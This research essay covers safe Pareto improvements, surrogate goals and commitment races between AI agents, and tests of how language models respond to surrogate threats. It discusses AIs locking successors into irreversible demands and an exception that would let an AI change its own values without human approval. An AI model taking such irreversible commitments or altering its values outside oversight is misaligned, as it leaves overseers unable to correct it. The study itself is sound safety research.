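Player i thus accepts any outcome that raises its own payoff enough and gives the counterpart exactly the counterpart's PMM payoff. After a clash at (0, 0), player 1 adds the outcomes from (1, 1) to (3, 1), and player 2 adds those from (1, 1) to (1, 3). These two lines meet at (1, 1), so the players now have at least one outcome they both accept.

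Theorem 3 generalises this to any subjective equilibrium in which some player gets less than its PMM payoff. If all players extend their sets in this way, their new programs also form a subjective equilibrium under the same beliefs, and every player gets at least its PMM payoff. The theorem requires that the players can vary outcomes continuously, for instance through lotteries, and that adding outcomes at least as good for everyone as the current choice never makes the selection function pick something worse for anyone. It depends most heavily on its assumptions about the players' beliefs.

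Intuitively, a player loses nothing by accepting outcomes that give the other side no more than it would get by fully conceding. In the Scheduling Game, player 2 would get 1 in slot 1 if it fully conceded, and the outcomes player 1 adds after a clash also give player 2 exactly 1. These additions therefore don't reward player 2 for holding out instead of conceding, and as long as player 2's own set stays the same, they can help player 1 but not hurt it.

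Player 1 cannot safely be more generous. If it also accepted (2, 2), a counterpart that would have agreed to (3, 1) might drop (3, 1) from its set and hold out for (2, 2), where it gets 2 instead of 1.

A player could instead add only its own favourite outcome, and a similar argument would show that this also leaves it no worse off. DiGiovanni and colleagues reply that the player could still add the line down to the PMM without doing worse, and that players will prefer the larger set when their expected payoff is the same. The guarantee depends on this preference because Theorem 3 shows only that extending the set is no worse for a player, not that it is strictly better.

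### How much the guarantee is worth

The PMM can guarantee very little. Macé and colleagues describe two countries that can divide a territory worth 100 however they like, or fight a war that leaves each with −50. Dividing these numbers by ten gives the pie of 10 and the war worth −5 to each. The efficient outcomes include (10, 0) and (0, 10), so each player's lowest payoff in an efficient outcome is 0, and the PMM is (0, 0). The guarantee protects each side from losing 5 in a war, but they may still waste the entire pie.

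How much the guarantee protects each side depends on how bad full concession would be. If both sides would rather accept any demand than be annihilated, the guarantee rules out mutual annihilation. Macé and colleagues stress this kind of case. If a player would rather fight than concede everything, its PMM payoff is lower than its payoff from war, so the guarantee does not protect it from war.

DiGiovanni and colleagues also prove that the bound is tight, so their assumptions can't guarantee a better result. They let the players renegotiate for any fixed number of rounds, with each round starting from the previous result and leaving everyone better off. Even so, in any bargaining problem that meets some technical conditions, there are beliefs under which the players finish only slightly above the PMM. Each player expects the other to concede almost everything by the last round, so each offers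 very little in earlier rounds. In the pie example, they might end up with 0.01 each. Players who expected smaller concessions from each other could do much better, but the assumptions don't rule out these optimistic beliefs.

### Testing the assumptions

Earlier proposals aimed at the PMM too. Macé and colleagues credit Yudkowsky with a joint procedure that guarantees the PMM if everyone uses it. They also showed when each player would choose to join, which depends on what players believe about how others will react.

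Players must be certain that their counterparts will not punish them for being willing to renegotiate. The Center on Long-Term Risk defends this assumption roughly as follows. If agent A offers a fallback outcome only to counterparts that do not bargain harder against agents willing to use SPIs, agent B would lose the fallback by bargaining harder, so A has little reason to expect B to do so.

This defence assumes that B responds to the details of A's program. B may prefer to ignore those details, because an agent that reacts to everything it learns is easier to exploit. It might instead base its demands on something cruder, such as whether its counterpart uses SPIs at all. In the pie example, B might demand 8 from agents that use SPIs and 5 from everyone else. A would then be worse off for taking part, however carefully it had worded its offer.

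The players must also be able to verify each other's counterfactual behaviour, meaning what each program would have done against a different one. The renegotiation program relies on this to work out what the two defaults would have done. Without it, an agent could not tell whether its counterpart had raised its demands because renegotiation would make failed bargaining less harmful. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that players can read each other's source code exactly and recognise a renegotiation program by its form. That may be hard with a trained neural network, which has no separate, readable default program. The Center plans to study whether surrogate goals could make verification easier. If a principal fully delegated bargaining to an AI with a surrogate goal, counterparts might need to verify only the change of goal.

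The theorem also assumes that players commit independently. According to Macé and colleagues, each player must either believe that its choice of program reveals almost nothing about the other's, or ignore whatever it does reveal.

### A flaw in the algorithm

The researcher Lukas Finnveden found a more specific problem with Algorithm 2, the paper's version of conditional set-valued renegotiation. A program that has extended its set offers the PMM as a fallback to any counterpart that uses the same type of algorithm, however aggressively that counterpart renegotiates. The counterpart therefore risks less by being aggressive.

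The Scheduling Game shows how offering a fallback can hurt the player that offers it. Suppose player 2 can either agree to a coin toss worth 2 to each player or hold out for slot 2, which is worth 3 to it. Without a fallback, player 2 gets 0 if holding out fails, so holding out is better only if the probability that player 1 gives way is more than two thirds. If player 1's program guarantees player 2 a payoff of 1 when holding out fails, the threshold drops to one half. For any probability between those two values, player 2 does best with a program that accepts the coin toss from players who offer no fallback and holds out against those who do. Player 1 then gets 1 instead of 2 because it made the offer, a punishment that Theorem 3 assumes does not happen.

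The proposed repair is to make the offer conditional, so that player 1's program would extend its set only if player 2's program did not respond by accepting fewer outcomes. Holding out would then forfeit the fallback, and the threshold would return to two thirds. The Center thinks this repair seems straightforward but has yet to confirm that it works formally. One of the paper's authors called it promising but was not very confident in it. The repair would also make the result depend even more on verifiable counterfactuals, because player 1's program would have to determine what player 2's would have accepted without the offer.

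Macé and colleagues have since become more cautious about the result. In their 2024 summary, they listed "mild assumptions on players' beliefs" among its requirements. In a July 2026 update at the top of the summary, they said they had softened their claims about how plausible the assumptions were, and the requirement now reads "arguably strong assumptions".

### The justification gap

Oesterheld has pointed out a different gap in the case for surrogate goals and SPIs. Showing that an SPI is better for everyone than the default does not show that a player should choose it, because that player may have other options that are even better for them.

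Suppose that, in the Demand Game, Aliceland's parliament could bind its army to demand the desert whatever happened, instead of leaving the choice to its delegate, and that it expected Bobbesia to yield. Aliceland would then expect a payoff of 2, whereas the SPI might give it 0, 1 or 2. It could prefer to bind its army even if it agreed that the SPI is safer than the default.

One reply is to look for an SPI that improves on any program a player might choose, so that no particular default is special. The Center describes DiGiovanni and colleagues' work as an attempt at this. For example, Aliceland could bind its army to demand the desert and add a renegotiation procedure in case Bobbesia had done the same. Whichever program Aliceland liked best, adding renegotiation would make it at least as good for Aliceland. But this holds only if Bobbesia would not punish Aliceland for adding the procedure,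 so the doubts about that assumption apply here too.

Oesterheld also discusses decision factorization, which means treating the adoption of a surrogate goal as a separate decision. The agent first considers only whether having the goal is better than not having it. After adopting the goal, it can still make other commitments. This helps an agent that already has reason to take the decisions in that order. An agent that compares every combination of goals and commitments at once would still need a reason to separate them.

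## What safe Pareto improvements do and do not change about a commitment race

The Center on Long-Term Risk's April 2026 agenda gives an example in which two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource, and each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both may lock in this demand before either learns that the other has, and the demands then total 120%. This is the kind of disaster Kokotajlo warned of in *The Commitment Races problem*. The Center hopes that AIs can also use their ability to commit to help them cooperate, and it considers safe Pareto improvements a promising way to do so.

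### Why a promise to back down is not enough

The Center doubts that the AIs could solve this problem by each demanding 60% unless it finds that the other has made an incompatible commitment, because each might expect the other to exploit the exception. Suppose A promises to settle for 40% if B has also locked in 60%. If B foresees this, it can get 60% by demanding 60%, so it has no reason to ask for less. A can foresee this too, and may leave the promise out. If B reasons the same way about its own promise, both unconditional demands remain.

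An SPI leaves both agents' demands unchanged but changes what happens if those demands are incompatible. In another of the Center's examples, two agents negotiate over the values of a successor AI. A demands a 50% share, while B demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if A refuses. If both use renegotiation programs, they make the same demands, but after A refuses, each attempts a takeover without a doomsday device. They still fight, and A has not offered B any of the disputed 30%.

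Both agents need this provision in place before their commitments become irreversible. If A has already bound its successor to demand 50% and fight by any means, B's willingness to renegotiate helps neither of them.

### The first mover keeps its advantage

Suppose Aliceland's delegate in the Demand Game visibly commits to demanding the desert before Bobbesia's delegate has chosen. By default, Bobbesia's delegate refrains because 0 is better than −5, and the countries get 2 and 0. Under the SPI, it refrains for the same reason, since its instructions are to treat a standoff between leaders as war. The countries again get 2 and 0, although Bobbesia would actually have got 1 from a standoff.

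Safety requires this limitation, since a delegate that stood firm because the standoff was harmless would leave Aliceland worse off than it would be by default. The SPI therefore helps if both sides commit without seeing each other's commitment, but not if one commits first and the other yields.

Tobias Baumann acknowledged a similar limit in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*. The target may still give away resources, and a malicious agent may still grow more powerful through extortion. Baumann suggested combining surrogate goals with other measures against extortion.

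Some SPIs reduce the advantage of going first. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's game of Chicken with side payments, when one driver dares and the other swerves, the SPI raises the swerving driver's payoff from 1 to 3 and leaves the daring driver's at 5. The gap between winning and losing the race therefore falls from 4 to 2. If rushing has drawbacks of its own, such as less time to think, a smaller gap could lead some agents to wait. But the gap in the Demand Game stays at 2, so not all SPIs reduce the advantage.

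### How a cheaper collision could raise demands

Making incompatible demands less harmful can tempt agents to demand more, as in the earlier example of two AIs dividing a pie. The payoffs of the Demand Game illustrate how large this effect could be. Let p be the probability that the other side demands the desert. The expected payoff is 2(1 − p) − 5p, or 2 − 7p, for demanding and 1 − p for refraining. Demanding is better only if p is below 1/6.

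Under the SPI, each principal's true payoff from a collision is 1, so a principal acting on its own payoffs would make the demand regardless of p. The delegates don't reason this way because they act on altered payoffs. But each parliament still chooses whom to appoint and what advice to give, and it could make those choices knowing that a collision would lead only to a harmless standoff.

A country that stays out of the scheme would then face a tougher opponent and a real army. Suppose Bobbesia stays out and demands one time in six. If Aliceland also demands one time in six, they go to war one time in 36. If Aliceland always demands because it was counting on the SPI, they go to war one time in six. Bobbesia can avoid war by always refraining, but then it gets 0 instead of an average of 5/6 against the more moderate Aliceland.

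The Center compares this problem to moral hazard, the tendency of people with insurance to take more risks. It expects agents to take part in an SPI only if doing so does not encourage their counterparts to demand more. It has proposed two ways to make this condition precise:

- **Participation independence.** An agent's demands are the same as if its counterpart had not taken part in the SPI.
- **Foreknowledge independence.** An agent's demands are the same as if it had known beforehand that its counterpart would not take part.

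An agent can satisfy participation independence without satisfying foreknowledge independence. In the Center's example, an agent demands 60% whether or not its counterpart participates, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known in advance that the counterpart would not. Likewise, the Aliceland that always demands treats participants and non-participants alike, but it chose that policy because it expected Bobbesia to participate.

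The case for participation independence is that a counterpart does not weaken its bargaining position by joining if it would face the same demand otherwise. When agents choose their programs independently, renegotiation programs satisfy participation independence automatically because they make the same demands of everyone.

The Center is less sure of the argument for foreknowledge independence, though some researchers consider the condition important. Its main attraction is that if an AI makes the same demands it would have made without an SPI, giving it one cannot make conflict more likely with AIs that refuse to use the SPI. The Center calls its definitions of both conditions provisional.

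### Whether agents can bargain as if the improvement did not exist

The researcher Vojta Kovarik made an earlier version of this objection. Kovarik thinks an SPI works fully as intended only if everyone involved behaves, outside the bargaining, as if SPIs did not exist. Kovarik doubts that this is realistic in many settings, but notes that the inventors of SPIs already knew of the difficulty.

Kovarik illustrates the objection with a caravan that meets bandits. If the bandits carry real weapons, the caravan gets 3 by giving in and −2 by resisting, so it gives in. Suppose the caravan commits to treating harmless weapons exactly like real ones, and the bandits switch to harmless weapons. The caravan now gets 4 by giving in and 9 by resisting, so the merchant who sends it does best by telling it to resist every demand. The caravan keeps its promise to treat both kinds of weapon alike, but the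 bandits are worse off than if they had kept their real weapons.

Bandits who foresee this may refuse the arrangement. Toughness can also spread without anyone deciding to exploit the SPI, if merchants with tougher caravans earn more and others copy them.

One reply is that the caravan should make a stronger promise to respond as it would if only real weapons existed, whatever weapons the bandits carry. Kovarik agreed that this would solve the problem but did not know how anyone could make such a promise. A world without SPIs might have had such a different history that nobody could say what the caravan would have done there. Foreknowledge independence is less demanding because it depends only on what an agent would do if it expected one particular counterpart to stay out, but others would still have to verify a choice that the agent never made.

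Oesterheld accepts that the problem is real. If people spent 20 years making decisions about their AI systems knowing that they would eventually use surrogate goals, those decisions could change how the AIs bargain. But he thinks the problem is manageable when the interaction is isolated. For example, two people could send lawyers to negotiate and commit by contract to pay the lawyers according to the payoffs in the SPI. Even if a lawyer knew that the client did not mind a harmless standoff, the lawyer would lose money by causing one, and so would ignore the client's pleas never to give in.

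The client could still hire a more aggressive lawyer from the start. Oesterheld thinks this would often be difficult, while Kovarik suspects that people are better at it than they realise. The objection seems weaker for an agent that adopts a surrogate goal by modifying itself immediately, because the new goal then guides all its later decisions.

### Why the order of commitments matters

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove their guarantee for players who submit programs simultaneously. This assumption holds for the collision in the 60% example, because neither AI has seen the other's commitment, but it fails when an agent announces its commitment early to influence others, which is what drives a race. The Center has unpublished work suggesting that the core argument does not need simultaneous commitments, but the Center still has to check this more carefully.

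Letting agents read each other's programs does not remove the commitment races problem. DiGiovanni wrote in an online discussion that the problem is that agents lack common knowledge before they choose their programs. An agent's program can respond to its counterpart's, but the agent must choose that program without knowing what its counterpart will choose.

For surrogate goals, the order of an agent's own decisions may matter most. The Center thinks surrogate goals arguably work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments. An agent that already has the surrogate goal wants to avoid threats against that goal, so it has a reason not to provoke them with excessive demands. But if an agent sets its demands first, knowing that a successor will have the surrogate goal, it has nothing to lose from those threats. The timing therefore matters more if counterparts insist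 on foreknowledge independence.

### Is adopting an improvement itself a race?

Safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) could themselves become the subject of a commitment race. If SPIs are harder to agree on after one side has committed, an agent that moves second could lose the chance to agree on one. Agents may also prefer different SPIs, and one that commits to accepting only its favourite could force the other to choose between that SPI and none. This would repeat the original race, although the stakes might be lower.

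Kovarik's caravan example shows how agents could also clash over whether to use an SPI at all. Bandits who believe they are choosing first may commit to real weapons so that the caravan will give in. A caravan that believes it is choosing first may commit to resisting because it expects harmless weapons. If both are mistaken, the caravan resists real weapons and people get shot. In an online discussion of Kovarik's objections, one commenter suggested that it may be important to make certain commitments before studying some questions in game theory, because a researcher who learns too much first could lose a commitment race.

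However, the incentive to rush seems weaker for SPIs than in the original race, except where the parties disagree about which SPI to use. In Chicken, each driver wants to be the only one who commits to going straight. With an SPI, both sides benefit if both adopt it, and an agent doesn't give up a larger share by adopting it later. An agent also has to adopt a surrogate goal before making its own demands, but not before its rival adopts one, so it faces time pressure only if it is in a hurry to make demands.

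The Center's practical concern is lock-out, in which an early decision removes the option, or the incentive, to use an SPI later. It gives the example of developers who forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs wiped out humanity, nobody could give that approval, and the AI could no longer adopt a surrogate goal. The developers could have made an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult any humans.

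The Center expects AIs to use SPIs by default, but does not consider this overwhelmingly likely. It wants to compile a checklist of simple mistakes that could lock out SPIs, and it mainly asks developers to preserve the option of using SPIs rather than adopt them early. It concedes that the checklist may help little if most of the risk comes from commitment races in general, which it considers hard to influence reliably.

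### Remedies aimed at the race itself

Some proposals aim to prevent the collision rather than make it less harmful. The boomerang protocol does this by delaying when commitments bind. Agents register their commitments with a shared authority, such as a blockchain or an international body. Each commitment remains tentative for a fixed period, during which the agent decides whether to confirm or withdraw it. The agent submits this decision sealed and reveals it when the period ends. An agent can make its decision depend on another agent's only if the other agent's period ends earlier.

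Suppose Alice and Bob are playing Chicken. Alice registers a commitment to go straight, and Bob does the same one second later without seeing hers. During the delay, Bob discovers the clash and submits the decision "withdraw if Alice confirms". Alice confirms, so Bob swerves. In the proposal's example, Alice gains 10 and Bob loses 20, whereas each would have lost 100 in a crash.

The protocol still rewards the first agent to register, so one race remains at the start. Bob could also refuse to withdraw, either as a gamble or to build a reputation for ruthlessness. The hardest part is getting everyone to use the protocol, since agents could make binding commitments outside it. An SPI could still help if the protocol failed and both drivers went straight.

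The graded penalties in *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* need no shared authority. Each side demands a share and destroys anything the other takes beyond the remainder. It also destroys another half a percentage point of the other's share for every point by which its own final share falls short of its demand. If both sides demand d%, with d above 50, each ends up with (200 − 3d)%, or nothing if that is negative. Losses are modest when the demands barely overlap, but demands of 60%, as in the Center's example, leave each side with only 20%.

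The post's author expected superintelligent agents to predict each other well enough to keep the overlap small. On 13 April 2025, the author gave the solution a 75% chance of working. Three days later, the author reported a possible flaw, which was that agents might make an exception for stubborn rivals. An SPI could replace the destruction with something less wasteful, but both sides would have to keep bargaining as if the destruction were real. Otherwise, the penalties would not discourage excessive demands.

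### Evidence from language models

The Center plans to test whether language models make or recommend commitments that rule out SPIs, and whether they overlook SPIs that would clearly help. It also wants to know whether models misunderstand SPIs, or make high-stakes commitments without looking into alternatives when they have the time and tools to do so. The tests would begin with ordinary conversations and move on to negotiations between AI agents that delegate to other agents. The agenda links to one preliminary example. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) gives further guidance on how to run the tests and what should count as a clear failure.

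In April 2026, the Center reported an informal impression that current models were mostly poor at reasoning about SPIs, even with plenty of background material, though they helped with some tasks. Newer models may do better. The Center also cautions that clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining situations, and that results from current models may not apply to future ones.

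*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives more detailed evidence on whether models can act as if they had a surrogate goal. It uses 101 scenarios written with GPT-4's help. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy an advertisement or it will spread damaging rumours. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. The model should be equally likely to give in to either threat.

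Oesterheld and colleagues compared three main approaches:

- **Prompting.** They explained surrogate goals to the model and told it to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning.** They trained the model further on examples of the desired responses.
- **Three separate steps.** They had the model detect a surrogate threat, translate it into the corresponding ordinary threat, and respond to the translation, using a fresh conversation for each step.

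Fine-tuning matched the models' responses to ordinary threats most closely. The three-step method was almost as close, and simple prompting was much worse. The three-step method had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 scenarios that involved burning money but no threat, it changed the models' behaviour by at most about 1–5%, compared with about 9% for fine-tuning.

These experiments used older models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. In preliminary tests, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones, so Oesterheld and colleagues had to add instructions against this. The scenarios tested how a model responds to a single threat, not whether it would rush to commit or whether a counterpart would believe the model had a surrogate goal.

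The three-step method partly addresses the problem of inflated demands. The model that makes the final decision receives only the translated threat, so the harmlessness of the real threat cannot make it less likely to give in. But the person who chooses and instructs the model knows that the real threat is harmless, and could still pick a model that gives in less often.
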